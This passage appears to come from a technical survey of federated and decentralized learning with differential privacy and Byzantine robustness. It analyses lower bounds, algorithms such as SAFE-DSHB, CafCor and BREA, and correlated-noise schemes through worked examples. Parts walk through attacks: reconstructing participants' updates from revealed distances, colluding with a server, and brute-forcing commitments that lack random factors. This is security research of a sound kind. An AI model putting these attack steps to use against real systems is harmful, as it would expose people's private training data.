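The argument for the joint error from noise and filtering combines both ideas. One honest participant holds an arbitrary mixture of 1s and −1s, $f$ others hold only −1, and the rest hold only 1. The algorithm has to work for every group of $n-f$ honest participants, so Allouah and colleagues argue that its output must be a reasonably good estimate of the first participant's mean. That participant's noise hides its data from the server, and averaging over other participants doesn't help recover the mean. The limit for a single dataset then applies, with a weight of about $f/n$. It does not depend on $d$ because only one number is unknown. This part of the theorem requires only $\varepsilon < 1$ and a $\delta$ slightly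 below $1/m$.

However, the argument proves less than the formula suggests. Let $\hat\theta$ be the algorithm's output, $\bar{x}$ the one participant's mean and $\varrho$ the algorithm's error. The key step is the inequality

$$\varrho + \frac{4(f+1)}{n-f} \;\ge\; \frac{f+1}{n-f}\; \mathbb{E}\,(\hat\theta-\bar{x})^2 .$$

This is true for any output between −1 and 1, however inaccurate, because two numbers in that range have a squared difference of at most 4. The argument does establish that the joint cost never exceeds the order of $f/n$, and the robustness cost is already that large when $G \ge 1$.

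The theorem's constants reflect the same problem. The theorem covers only algorithms with an error of at most $(f+1)/(100(n-f))$, which is 0.0022 for ten participants and one attacker. But the paper's proof of the robustness cost implies an error of at least 0.0078 in that case, so the theorem covers no algorithm there.

The proof therefore establishes that privacy and robustness each reduce accuracy, but it doesn't show that combining them must reduce accuracy by more than the sum of the two separate losses. Other work gives some support for this additional loss. Allouah and colleagues cite comparable bounds for a simpler problem, in which each participant holds one record and answers a single question.

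### An algorithm that matches the formula

Allouah and colleagues also designed an algorithm, SAFE-DSHB, whose guaranteed error has the same three terms, up to a logarithmic factor. In each round, every honest participant clips its gradients and adds Gaussian noise as usual, but sends the server a running average of its noisy gradients (its momentum) instead of the latest one. The server uses a robust rule to combine the averages it receives, then moves the model a small step.

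Momentum matters more here than in training without noise. To keep the same total $\varepsilon$ over more rounds, participants must add more noise in each one, and the noise variance grows in proportion to the number of rounds $T$. Momentum keeps a running average of the gradients, which cancels much of this noise. For example, if each new gradient has a weight of 0.1, the noise in the average has about a nineteenth of the variance of the noise in a single gradient. SAFE-DSHB lowers the weight of new gradients as training goes on. For models whose error has a single, bowl-shaped minimum, the effect of a given amount of noise then falls as $1/T$. This offsets the growth in the noise, so the final error stays bounded however long training runs.

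The robust rule is smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging (SMEA). For every possible group of $n-f$ updates, it computes the largest eigenvalue of the group's covariance matrix, which is the variance along the direction in which the updates vary most. It then returns the average of the group with the smallest such eigenvalue.

Suppose four honest participants send $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, whose mean is $(0,0)$, and an attacker sends $(2,0)$. The four honest vectors have a variance of 0.5 in every direction. Replacing any one of them with the attacker's vector raises the largest variance to at least 0.69, so SMEA picks the honest vectors and returns their mean, $(0,0)$. The trimmed mean would return $(0.33, 0)$.

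Measuring variance one direction at a time suits privacy noise, which spreads honest updates in all directions. The $(f,\kappa)$ guarantee for standard rules allows an error proportional to the total variance across all $d$ parameters, while SMEA's guarantee uses only the variance in the direction where it is largest. When $d$ is much larger than the number of participants, the noise variance in that direction is only about $1/(n-f)$ of the total, or about a tenth with ten honest participants. This reduction makes the joint part of the error bound at most of the order of the part due to privacy alone, instead of $f$ times as large.

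The guarantee matches the formula only in order of magnitude. With ten participants and one attacker, noise contributes about 82 times as much to the error bound as it would if the rule computed the exact honest mean. The guarantee is also weaker for neural networks, whose error has no single minimum.

The bigger obstacle is computation. With 12 participants and two attackers there are 66 groups to compare, but with 100 participants and ten attackers there are about 17 trillion. Finding the largest eigenvalue for one group takes on the order of $d^3$ operations, or about 480 billion for the digit classifier, and the server has to repeat the search in every round. CAF, a later variant, avoids searching through all the groups. Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*, put its running time at the order of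 $f(nd^2+d^3)$, which is still too long for large neural networks.

### Why a trusted party has it easier

Two papers from 2022 found that privacy and robustness help each other, which seems to contradict the conflict between noise and filtering. But both papers assume that a trusted party holds all the data and has to protect only what it publishes.

*Privacy Induces Robustness* (Georgiev and Hopkins, 2022) shows that a differentially private procedure is automatically robust if it fails rarely enough. Differential privacy limits how much one record can change the probability of any outcome, including a bad answer. For example, when $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, each record an attacker replaces can raise the failure probability by a factor of at most $e^{0.1}$. Replacing 50 records can therefore raise it by a factor of at most $e^5 \approx 148$, so a procedure that originally failed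 once in a million runs would still fail no more than about once in 6,700.

A private procedure can tolerate a fixed share of corrupted records only if its failure probability shrinks exponentially as the dataset grows. If it failed a third of the time before any corruption, the guarantee would be gone after 11 records were replaced. The most accurate private procedures often meet this requirement, but many of the fast ones don't. Running a procedure repeatedly would make failure rarer, but every run reveals more about the data.

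Conversely, Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues (2022) turn robust procedures into private ones in *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation*. Their method scores each possible answer by the number of records that would have to change for the robust procedure to return that answer or one close to it. It then picks an answer at random, with probability proportional to $e^{-\varepsilon \cdot \text{score}}$. Replacing one record changes each score by at most 1, so the result is $2\varepsilon$-differentially private.

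For example, the median of the values 1 to 7 is 4, which has a score of 0. The answer 5 has a score of 1, since replacing the 1 with an 8 makes 5 the median. The answer 100 has a score of 4, because four of the seven values would have to be at least 100. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the answer 100 is about 55 times less likely than 4. Thousands of answers with the same score as 100 would still, together, be more likely than 4, but with 1,001 records such answers would have scores of around 500 and almost never come up. A procedure that tolerates more corruption gives bad answers higher scores, so it needs fewer records for privacy.

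Computing the scores is generally very slow, though Hopkins and colleagues found fast versions for some problems, such as estimating the mean and covariance of bell-curve data. They also give an example where their general analysis of the method requires more records than necessary. They call the broader relationship between privacy and robustness subtle.

Specifying who is curious resolves the contradiction with Allouah and colleagues. A trusted party can filter the exact updates and then add noise once, to a result that no single honest participant can change much. If the server or the other peers are curious, each honest participant has to add noise before anyone filters. Filtering then means finding malicious updates among noisy ones, and Byzantine participants don't have to add noise. Allouah and colleagues cite a result that local noise and robustness do not interfere with each other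 if attackers can only corrupt their data and must then add noise like everyone else.

Xiang and colleagues calculated the cost of both protections with a trusted server, using peer-level instead of record-level privacy. Their lower bound on the squared length of the honest gradient at the final model is of the order of

$$\frac{f}{n}\,G^2 + \left(1+\frac{f}{n}\right)\frac{d\,G^2\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2(n-f)^2}.$$

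The number of records per participant does not appear because, in the worst case, all of a participant's records are identical and having more of them doesn't help.

The $f/n$ in the brackets represents the extra error from combining the two protections. Since fewer than half of the participants are Byzantine, it increases the error due to privacy by less than 50%, which doesn't change its order of magnitude. The two protections therefore hardly conflict when there is a trusted server.

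The ByzULDP algorithm comes close to this bound for models whose loss has a single, bowl-shaped minimum. Participants send running averages of their clipped gradients without noise. The server mixes each average with the previous round's noisy result, takes the trimmed mean and adds noise once. The mixing shrinks the differences between participants, and therefore the influence of any one of them, so the server can add less noise. With $n$ participants, one honest participant can move the trimmed mean only by order $1/n$, which keeps the noise small in large groups.

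For comparison, Xiang and colleagues cite the guarantee of an earlier algorithm that does not trust the server. For large models, its joint cost is of the order of $f$ times the privacy cost, instead of $f/n$ times. With 250 Byzantine participants out of 1,000, these factors are 250 and one quarter. Both are guarantees for particular algorithms, so better algorithms or proofs might narrow the gap. In experiments with these numbers of participants, on images of digits and clothes, ByzULDP with the trimmed mean was also more accurate than the earlier algorithm when both had to protect privacy.

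### Noise and performance on new data

These bounds all concern how well a model fits the training data, but users care about its performance on new data. The difference between the two is the generalization error. Noise can reduce this error because it prevents a model from memorising individual records. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) found in *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* that, under attack, adding noise increases the generalization error when there is little noise and reduces it when there is a lot.

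The analysis of SAFE-DSHB without momentum measures the algorithm's stability, which is how much the trained model's loss can change if one training record changes. If no single record has much effect on the loss, the model can't be relying on memorised records, and its generalization error is small.

A Byzantine participant can make a single record matter a great deal by attacking only if it believes that record is in the training data. In the attack that Boudou and colleagues construct, the attackers first observe honest updates for several rounds and use them to test whether the record is present. If they conclude that it is, they start sending malicious updates just close enough to the honest ones for SMEA to include them.

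Noise makes the record harder to detect, but it also spreads out the honest updates, which lets the attackers send more extreme ones. Suppose the attackers accept a false alarm rate of 5%. If the record shifts their measurement by three standard deviations of the noise, they detect it 91% of the time. In that case, a little more noise barely affects detection and mainly strengthens the attack. If the shift is only a tenth of a standard deviation, they detect it 6% of the time, barely above the false alarm rate. At that point, the attackers can no longer make their behaviour depend on the record.

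For models whose error is bowl-shaped, the change in loss is at most of the order of

$$\gamma M^2 T\left(\frac{1}{(n-f)m} + \sqrt{\kappa} + \sqrt{\kappa}\,\frac{\sigma}{M}\sqrt{1+\frac{d}{n-f}}\right),$$

where $\gamma$ is the step size, $M$ the greatest length of any record's gradient and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise. The last term, which grows with the noise, exists only if there are both Byzantine participants and noise. Boudou and colleagues prove that their attack can do about this much damage to SMEA in the low-noise regime. For this algorithm, then, noise and robustness really do interact, though the proof doesn't rule out that a different algorithm could avoid it.

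When noise is high, a different bound applies. Differential privacy alone ensures that changing one record changes the expected loss by at most $e^{\varepsilon}-1+\delta$ times the greatest possible loss. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ that is about 11%, and it approaches zero as the noise increases. Once $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 0.7, the bound is larger than the greatest possible loss and is therefore uninformative. Apart from constants, the low-noise regime begins when $\varepsilon$ reaches about $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)}$, which is 3.4 for $\delta = 10^{-5}$. Boudou and colleagues say that practical privacy settings usually fall in the low-noise regime, where more privacy makes the generalization error worse.

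They tested this with only seven participants because SMEA was too slow for larger groups. Usually one participant was Byzantine, and each honest participant had 200 records. The attacker used a tuned version of inner product manipulation, and the noise ranged from an eighth of a reference level to 32 times that level. With logistic regression on artificial data and on handwritten digits, the generalization error first rose in proportion to the noise and then fell. A small neural network on CIFAR-10 showed a similar but less clear pattern. The theory was less accurate about model size. Larger models generalized worse at low noise, but the error was not proportional to the square root of $d$, although the bound suggests it should be.

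A low generalization error doesn't make a model useful. A digit classifier that guesses at random is right 10% of the time on both training data and new data, so it has no generalization error. Very strong noise pushes a model toward random guessing, and the training error that Allouah and colleagues analyse keeps growing as the noise increases. The high-noise regime therefore doesn't avoid the conflict.

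### What applies to peers without a server

The lower bound of Allouah and colleagues assumes that participants communicate only with a curious server. It still applies to peers that exchange noisy updates in the clear, because a server could run any such protocol by relaying the messages. If a peer's noise protects its data even from someone who reads everything it sends, the relayed protocol meets the theorem's definition of privacy. Privacy and robustness then reduce accuracy at least as much as they do with a server. The same holds for a sparse network, since a server could relay messages along those links too. A peer does know its own data exactly, but that is only one dataset out of $n$.

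This argument assumes that someone could read all of a peer's messages. In a sparse network, curious peers that are not its direct neighbors receive its updates only mixed with those of many other peers. A protocol that limits only what peers can learn from the messages they actually receive could need less noise, and the bound would not apply to it.

SAFE-DSHB is harder to transfer to peer-to-peer networks than the lower bound is. In a fully connected network with reliable broadcast, all honest peers receive the same list of updates, so each can run SMEA on its own and get the same result. However, this setup requires that fewer than a third of the peers be Byzantine, rather than fewer than half, and every peer must run the computationally intensive search. In a sparse network, peers filter different lists and their models diverge, a case the proof does not cover.

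The attack of Boudou and colleagues assumes that Byzantine participants can read the messages honest participants send to the server, which would require intercepting them. This assumption is easier to meet in peer-to-peer learning when peers exchange updates in the clear, because they send those updates directly to their neighbours.

The lower bound does not apply to MPC because the bound assumes a server that reads every message. In the earlier secret-sharing example, a server that relayed the shares 10, 2 and 5 unencrypted could work out the secret number 7, so the peer would have no privacy by the theorem's definition. In practice, the peer has privacy because no recipient, and no small group of colluding recipients, has enough shares to work out the secret.

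Peers that use MPC can therefore filter exact updates and add noise once to the result, as a trusted party would. If too few peers collude to reconstruct the secrets, noise and filtering together can harm the model as little as Xiang and colleagues found with a trusted server. But the peers have to carry out every comparison in the filter on hidden numbers.

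## Can peers protect their data with less noise?

A peer that sends its updates in the clear needs enough noise to hide its data from someone who reads every message. Two methods need less noise. In gossip averaging, a peer's update mixes with other peers' noise before it reaches distant peers. In the other method, pairs of peers add noise that cancels in the sum of their updates. Both methods work well if everyone averages honestly, but a filter against Byzantine peers interferes with both. Only cancelling noise has a version whose proof covers filtering, and that version, CafCor, uses a server.

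### Borrowing noise from other peers

Suppose ten peers each add noise with a standard deviation of 1 to a private value, and an observer sees only the average. Changing one peer's value by 1 moves the average by 0.1, while the noise in the average has a standard deviation of about 0.32. The change is about a third as large as the noise, whereas in the peer's own message the two would be equal. In general, $n$ peers who reveal only their average can each reduce their noise by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$ for the same privacy, which is the reduction a trusted aggregator would allow.

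In gossip averaging, an observer also sees intermediate values and can compare them across rounds. Koskela and Kulkarni (2025) worked out when gossip is as private as a trusted aggregator in *Differential Privacy of Decentralized Learning*. In their model, every peer adds fresh, independent Gaussian noise to its contribution each round, and the network averages with fixed, symmetric weights. The observer reads the noisy state of one peer $i$ for $T$ rounds and tries to learn about another peer $j$.

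Let $\Delta$ be the largest effect that one of $j$'s records can have on what the observer sees, measured so that the privacy loss depends only on $\Delta$ divided by the noise level. If the observer saw $j$'s contributions with only $j$'s own noise, $\Delta^2$ would be $T$. With a trusted aggregator it would be $T/n$. For gossip,

$$\Delta^2 \;\le\; T\,\max_{\theta}\, \mu_{ij}(\theta) + \text{a constant}.$$

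Here $\theta$ describes how quickly a change in $j$'s contributions alternates from round to round, and $\mu_{ij}(\theta)$ measures how visible that pattern is at peer $i$ relative to the noise there. If the change is the same in every round, $\mu_{ij}$ is always $1/n$. Gossip therefore matches the trusted aggregator, up to the constant, if no alternating pattern is more visible than this steady one. Anyone who knows the averaging weights can check this condition in advance.

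Well-connected networks tend to pass the test. In random networks of 50 peers, some pairs failed when links were scarce, but no sampled pair failed once the network was connected well enough. In a large ring, any two peers less than about a sixth of the way round from each other fail. In a ring of 50, peers up to eight links apart fail, by Koskela and Kulkarni's formula.

They also trained a digit classifier with 50 peers. At $\varepsilon = 2$ it was practically as accurate as one trained with a trusted aggregator, even in a sparse network where each pair of peers had a 15% chance of being linked. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$ the classifier trained in the sparse network was less accurate than the one trained with a trusted aggregator.

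However, the privacy guarantee does not formally cover this training run. It holds only if each contribution depends solely on the data and on what the observer has already seen. A real gradient also depends on the peer's current model, which the observer may not have seen. The analysis also assumes that the observer sees only one peer's state, but an ordinary curious peer receives a separate message from each neighbour. A neighbour's first message contains only that neighbour's own noise, so mixing mainly protects a peer's data from more distant peers.

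### Robust rules mix less

*Unified Privacy Guarantees for Decentralized Learning via Matrix Factorization* (Bellet, Cyffers and colleagues, 2025) gives a single method for calculating privacy loss in a wide range of gossip algorithms. It covers attackers who see every message, those who see only what a peer receives, and those who see everything except secrets shared by other peers. Like Koskela and Kulkarni's analysis, it requires the algorithm to be linear, meaning that everything an attacker can observe is a weighted sum of gradients and noise.

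Robust rules are not linear, because the weight they give an update depends on its value. Suppose a peer receives the noisy values 1.2, 4.0 and 9.1. Their average, 4.77, contains noise from all three senders, while their median, 4.0, is a single sender's message and contains only that sender's noise. The trimmed mean of a longer list averages several messages, but it discards the trimmed peers' noise along with their updates.

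Byzantine peers may also fail to add noise. The linear analysis can account for this by leaving their noise out of the calculation, as it does for colluding observers. Attackers can also choose values that make a filter discard other honest updates, which leaves less noise to hide the victim's update. The linear analysis can't account for this attack.

If mixing fails, only a peer's own noise protects its data. In a network of 50, a peer that counted on the full advantage of mixing would have added about a seventh of the usual noise. With $\delta = 10^{-5}$, a guarantee of $\varepsilon = 1$ would then weaken to about $\varepsilon = 9$ against someone who reads its messages directly. Neither paper analyses robust rules, so a peer that expects Byzantine neighbours can't safely rely on their results to reduce its noise.

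### Noise that cancels in the sum

Suppose three peers hold the updates 1, 2 and 3. As in secure aggregation, each pair shares a secret random number, which one of them adds and the other subtracts. Peers 1 and 2 share 50, peers 1 and 3 share −30, and peers 2 and 3 share 20. They send

- peer 1: 1 + 50 − 30 = 21,
- peer 2: 2 − 50 + 20 = −28,
- peer 3: 3 + 30 − 20 = 13.

With the shared noise, the messages reveal little about the updates, but their sum is still 6. An exact sum is not differentially private, so each peer also adds a smaller amount of independent noise, which stays in the sum and limits what it reveals.

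When $n$ peers add independent local noise, the squared error of their sum is $n$ times what it would be if a trusted server added the noise. *Local Differential Privacy with Correlated Noise Achieves Central-DP Optimal Cost* (Pathegama, Avasarala and colleagues, 2026) proves that suitably correlated noise can, in principle, bring the error as close as desired to the best a trusted server could achieve. Earlier similar results covered Gaussian noise, while this one holds for the stricter form of differential privacy with $\delta = 0$. The paper does not address how peers can generate the correlated noise securely, and it assumes that everyone's message goes into the sum.

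Filtering stops the noise from cancelling. If a filter drops peer 3's message, the other two messages add up to −7 instead of 3. The error of −10 is the noise that peers 1 and 2 shared with peer 3, and it remains whether or not peer 3 was Byzantine.

The shared noise also makes it harder to choose which peer to drop. The honest updates 1, 2 and 3 are close together, so an attacker who sent 10 would normally stand out, but a 10 doesn't stand out among the noisy messages 21, −28 and 13.

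### Who should share noise, and what if a peer leaves?

In a sparse network, the simplest arrangement is for each pair of neighbours to share noise, as in the 2024 protocol DECOR. Rodio, Chen and Larsson (2025), in *Optimizing Privacy-Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Learning with Generalized Correlated Noise*, point out that DECOR misses many chances to cancel noise. In a star network of ten peers, for example, only nine of the 45 possible pairs are neighbours.

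The CorN-DSGD algorithm allows any pattern of correlation among the peers' Gaussian noise. It finds the pattern that leaves the least noise after one round of averaging while meeting a chosen privacy level. This is a convex optimisation problem, which was solved for up to 100 peers. CorN-DSGD cancelled more noise than correlating noise only between neighbours, especially in weakly connected networks.

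The best noise pattern depends on the averaging weights, so a filter that changes the weights undoes some of the benefit. In the basic version, all peers generate their noise from the same seed, so a curious peer could reproduce everyone else's noise and subtract it. That version protects only against outsiders, and Rodio and colleagues treat curious peers separately.

With more precise privacy accounting, peers can add less noise without changing the protocol. *Mitigating Privacy-Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Federated Learning via f-Differential Privacy* (2025) tested this for correlated noise on rings and grids of 16 peers and found it helped most when $\varepsilon$ was small.

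When a peer loses its connection, the noise it shared with others is left uncancelled, just as when a filter drops a peer. *Dropout-Robust Mechanisms for Differentially Private and Fully Decentralized Mean Estimation* (Sabater, Ben Mokhtar and Ramon, 2025) avoids shared noise with a protocol called INCA, in which each peer cancels its own noise over time. For example, a peer with the value 5 might draw the random numbers 4 and −2. It first feeds 5 + 4 − 2 = 7 into the gossip, then −4, then 2, which adds up to 5. Gossip spreads each contribution through the network before the peer adds the next, so an observer who misses some of the messages can't easily recombine the contributions. Each peer also adds a little permanent noise to its value to protect the final average.

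If nobody leaves permanently, the result is about as accurate as with a trusted server. If a peer leaves early, the error comes only from the contributions it never made. INCA can also feed in the private value gradually, which keeps the temporary noise smaller. In Sabater and colleagues' experiments, this greatly reduced the accuracy lost to dropouts compared with earlier methods.

INCA's privacy depends on some messages staying hidden from the attacker. Sabater and colleagues show that privacy can fail if peers never change neighbours and the attacker can continually observe at least two honest peers. They also assume that everyone follows the protocol. A Byzantine peer could contribute anything. A filter that rejected some of an honest peer's messages could discard noise but keep the later contribution meant to cancel it.

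### CafCor: cancelling noise with a filter

*Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2025) presents CafCor, which is designed for a curious server and $n$ participants, up to $f$ of whom are malicious. The malicious participants may also help the server spy on the others. Before training, every pair of participants agrees on a secret random seed over an encrypted channel. Both can then use the seed to generate matching noise in every round without communicating again. A hundred participants need 4,950 seeds, but each seed is only a number, and each pair exchanges it only once.

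In every round, each honest participant

1. averages its gradients over a batch and clips the result to length $C$,
2. adds independent Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma_{\text{ind}}^2$ to every parameter,
3. adds or subtracts the noise it shares with each other participant, which has variance $\sigma_{\text{cor}}^2$ per pair,
4. updates its momentum with the noisy gradient and sends it to the server.

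The server filters the messages and moves the model a step.

The privacy guarantee is peer-level. Let $N$ be the noise variance that a participant would need if it used only local noise. If all $f$ malicious participants give their seeds to the server and the two noise levels are equal, the theorem requires

$$\sigma_{\text{ind}}^2 = \sigma_{\text{cor}}^2 = \frac{2N}{n-f+1}.$$

With 100 participants, ten of them malicious, each level is about $0.022N$. A message contains one independent noise term and 99 shared ones, so its total noise variance is about $2.2N$, more than twice as much as with local noise. But the noise that honest participants share with one another cancels when their messages are averaged. The independent noise remains, as does the noise shared with malicious participants, who may not send their half. Together, these have about a quarter of the variance that local noise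 would leave in the average. With no malicious participants ($f = 0$), the fraction would be about one fiftieth.

According to the theorem, honest participants can omit the independent noise if at least one malicious participant keeps its seeds secret, because the server can't remove the noise they share with that participant. This is risky because the proof considers only the honest participants' messages, while the server also receives the malicious participant's message. If that message contains the shared noise, as the protocol prescribes, the noise cancels in the total and the server learns the exact sum, just as it could from 21, −28 and 13.

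### How the filter works

Because individual messages contain so much noise, correlated noise makes the system more vulnerable to malicious participants, as Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan's slides, *Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (2025), acknowledge. Their filter, CAF, is a faster relative of SMEA, the rule that searches every possible group of $n-f$ updates. CAF starts by giving every update a weight of 1. It then repeats these steps:

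1. Compute the weighted average and the direction in which the weighted updates vary most.
2. Store the average if the variance in that direction is the smallest so far.
3. Measure each update's squared distance from the average in that direction, and reduce its weight accordingly. The farthest update gets a weight of zero.

CAF stops when the weights add up to less than $n-2f$, and returns the stored average.

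This example reuses the honest updates from the SMEA example, $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, but the attacker now sends $(10,0)$. The average of all five is $(2,0)$, and the updates vary most along the first coordinate. The attacker's update is farthest from the average along that coordinate, so its weight falls to zero, while the honest updates keep weights between 0.86 and 0.98. The new average is $(0.03, 0)$, which CAF returns after one more pass.

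CAF is less exact than SMEA. If the attacker sends $(2,0)$, as in the original example, CAF stops after the first pass and returns $(0.4, 0)$, the plain average, instead of the honest mean. But CAF is much faster, because it needs only about $2f$ passes. A version of CAF that only approximates the direction of greatest variance runs in time on the order of $fnd\log d$, where $d$ is the number of parameters, so it is practical for much larger models than the exact version.

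CAF limits the error caused when filtering breaks the cancellation of shared noise, though it doesn't restore the cancellation. The honest participants' shared noise cancels in their plain average, and the squared distance between CAF's output and that average is guaranteed to be at most $\kappa$ times the variance of the honest messages in the direction where they vary most. For 100 participants and ten attackers, $\kappa$ is about 0.84. SMEA has the same kind of guarantee. The trimmed mean's guarantee depends on the total variance, so it allows a much larger error in a large model.

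The table compares the guarantees by the order of the error that noise causes, for models whose error has a single, bowl-shaped minimum. The last column sets the trusted server's value to 1 and ignores constants.

| Method | Order of the error | With $n = 100$ and $f = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted server, no attackers | $d/(n^2\varepsilon^2)$ | 1 |
| CafCor | $(f+1)\,d/(n^2\varepsilon^2)$ | 11 |
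| Local noise, no attackers | $d/(n\varepsilon^2)$ | 100 |
| CafCor with the trimmed mean instead of CAF | $f d/(n\varepsilon^2)$ | about 1,000 |

CafCor comes close to a trusted server if only a few participants are malicious. If their share stays fixed, its advantage over local noise stops growing as more people take part. With 10% malicious participants, for example, the error due to noise stays at about a tenth of that with local noise. Heterogeneity adds its usual error, of the order of $(f/n)\,G^2$.

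These rates do not contradict the lower bound for local noise. That bound applies when data must stay private from someone who knows everything except a participant's own randomness, but CafCor relies on the server not having the shared seeds. Allouah and colleagues leave open whether another algorithm could use shared seeds more effectively.

### How accurate are the models?

The main experiments had 100 participants with similar data, and either five or ten of them carried out the A Little Is Enough attack. The participants trained a network with 431,080 parameters for 30 rounds on handwritten digits (MNIST) or pictures of clothes (Fashion-MNIST).

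With five attackers who did not collude with the server, CafCor reached 83% accuracy on digits and 72% on clothes, matching plain averaging with a trusted server and no attackers. When all five colluded with the server, accuracy fell by 8 percentage points on digits and hardly at all on clothes. Ten colluding attackers lowered accuracy further, especially on digits, but CafCor was still far more accurate than plain averaging with local noise, which reached only about 30% even without attackers.

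The privacy guarantees in these tests were extremely weak. On digits, $\varepsilon$ was 26.4 with ten attackers and 27.8 with five, and on clothes it was 39.6. An $\varepsilon$ of 26.4 allows one participant's data to change the probability of an observation by a factor of about 300 billion. The experiments show that CafCor needs less noise than local protection for the same formal guarantee, but they don't show that it can train an accurate model with meaningful peer-level privacy. The theory suggests that more participants would help, as long as the number of attackers doesn't grow in proportion.

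Another test compared CAF with older filters. It used the noise of a trusted server and record-level privacy with $\varepsilon = 13.7$, so it shows how well the filters handle noisy updates in general, not correlated noise. Ten honest participants with differing data faced five attackers on digits or three on clothes. When the attackers trained on wrong labels, CAF reached about 90% accuracy, while the trimmed mean, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median barely exceeded 50% at best. Under sign flipping, CAF came close to 80%, the best result of any filter. MultiKrum matched CAF on clothes when the attackers used wrong labels, but did much worse in the other cases.

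### Replacing CafCor's server

If fewer than a third of the peers are Byzantine, each peer in a fully connected network with reliable broadcast could run CAF itself, just as it could run SMEA. Every peer would then see all the messages, as the server does, and would also know the noise it shares with each other peer. CafCor's theorem assumes that only malicious participants give away their seeds, so without a server the analysis would also have to include every curious peer that might pool its seeds with others. The extra noise needed is moderate. If 50 of 100 peers pool their seeds instead of ten, the same calculation gives about 1.8 times as much noise variance. The noise that curious peers share with honest peers still cancels in the average, because curious peers follow the protocol.

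Correlated noise is much harder to use in a sparse network. If four peers are connected in a line, the second receives messages from the first and third but not the fourth, so the noise shared by the third and fourth does not cancel at the second peer. Later rounds of gossip can cancel more of it when all peers average honestly, but even then Koskela and Kulkarni found that DECOR lost the most accuracy in sparse networks with strict privacy, which they attribute to leftover noise. With Byzantine peers, each honest peer would also filter a different set of updates, so an update that one peer accepts may be missing from another's average. CafCor's proof covers neither problem, and Allouah and colleagues describe earlier serverless methods with correlated noise as limited to averaging or not robust. Touat and colleagues avoid the need for cancellation by generating the noise inside MPC.

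## What leaks when peers compare hidden updates?

Cryptography can hide an update without making the model noisier, but a filter still has to identify updates that differ from the rest. Revealing a few intermediate results, such as the distances between updates, takes much less computation than keeping the whole calculation hidden, so several protocols do this. The remaining privacy depends on what they reveal and to whom, and in some cases it is far less than the designers intended.

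### Showing a server the distances

*Byzantine-Resilient Secure Federated Learning* (So, Güler and Avestimehr, 2020) presents BREA as the first protocol that lets a single server filter updates without reading them. Each participant rounds its update to whole numbers and splits it into secret shares, one for every participant. The participants then use the shares to calculate distances between updates.

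Suppose two participants hold 7 and 1 and hide them with the lines $7+3x$ and $1+5x$. The participants at $x = 1, 2, 3$ receive the shares 10, 13 and 16 of the first number and 6, 11 and 16 of the second. (The protocol keeps only remainders, but these numbers are too small for that to matter.) Each participant squares the difference between its two shares and sends the result to the server, which receives 16, 4 and 0. These points lie on the parabola $(6-2x)^2$, whose value at $x=0$ is 36, the squared distance between 7 and 1.

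Calculating distances requires more participants than adding does, because it takes three points to determine a parabola and only two to determine a line. To correct false results, the server also needs two extra results for each Byzantine participant.

Once the server has the distance between every pair of updates, it runs MultiKrum and announces whose updates it has selected. Each participant adds up its shares of those updates and sends the total to the server, which recovers the sum of the updates from these totals. If the server selected only one participant, the sum would be that participant's update, so honest participants can refuse to send their totals when the list is too short.

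In a test with 40 participants, 12 of them Byzantine, BREA recognised handwritten digits about as well as federated averaging did without attackers. But the attackers only sent random numbers, which are easy to filter out. With 12 possible attackers among 40 participants, BREA's guarantee also limits the server to at most 13 updates per round, so at least 15 honest updates go unused.

The server learns the final sum, the list of selected participants and all the distances. If each update is a single parameter, this can be enough to recover every participant's value. For example, if three participants hold 10, 12 and 15, the server learns that the values are 2, 3 and 5 apart and add up to 37. The only whole numbers that fit are 10, 12 and 15.

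The distances reveal much less about the updates when the model is large. Forty participants have 780 pairwise distances, but if the model has 7,850 parameters, their updates contain 314,000 numbers. Hou, Li and colleagues (2024) warn in *PriRoAgg* that the distances may still help a curious server reconstruct updates. *Perfect Privacy for Discriminator-Based Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning* (2025) traces this leak to Krum itself, which needs the distances to select updates.

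The server can learn far more from the distances if it colludes with participants. Suppose the victim's update is $(3,4)$ and two colluders send $(0,0)$ and $(1,0)$. Their squared distances from the victim's update are 25 and 20, so the server can compute the victim's first parameter as $(25-20+1)/2 = 3$. Each additional colluder can expose another parameter.

So and colleagues rule out collusion between the server and participants. Collusion is harder to rule out without a server, because some peer would have to receive the distances, and that peer always knows at least its own update.

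### A commitment that anyone can open

As its equations are written, BREA also reveals more than distances. To let recipients check their shares, each participant publishes a commitment of the form $g^w$, without the random factor $h^r$ of a Pedersen commitment. With the toy values used earlier, $g = 2$ and remainders after dividing by 23, the commitment to 5 is 9. Anyone can recover the 5 by calculating the commitments to 0, 1, 2 and so on until one equals 9.

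So and colleagues rely on the discrete logarithm problem to keep updates hidden, but it is hard only if the hidden number could be anywhere in an enormous range. In their main tests they round to multiples of 1/1,024, so a value between −1 and 1 has only 2,049 possibilities. A curious participant could try them all for each parameter and recover everyone's updates, despite the secret sharing. The random factor in a Pedersen commitment prevents this attack.

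### Revealing totals instead

A protocol can also avoid revealing results about individual pairs. Hou and colleagues propose a standard called aggregated privacy, which lets the server see statistics added up over all participants but nothing about any one of them. Their protocol is meant to meet this standard even if the server colludes with Byzantine participants. One version uses the signs of the updates to adjust the learning rate for each parameter, and another computes a geometric median.

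This limits the choice of filter. In *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, Egger and Bitar (2025) object that the sign-based rule mainly targets backdoors, which make a model fail only on chosen inputs, and that the geometric-median version is less robust than MultiKrum. The cryptography is also slow. Hou and colleagues' timing tests of the geometric-median version used ten participants and 1,000 parameters by default.

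Other protocols avoid comparisons by having each participant prove that its own hidden update is within a length limit. But Hou and colleagues point out that an attacker can stay within the limit and still plant a backdoor.

### Filtering noisy copies

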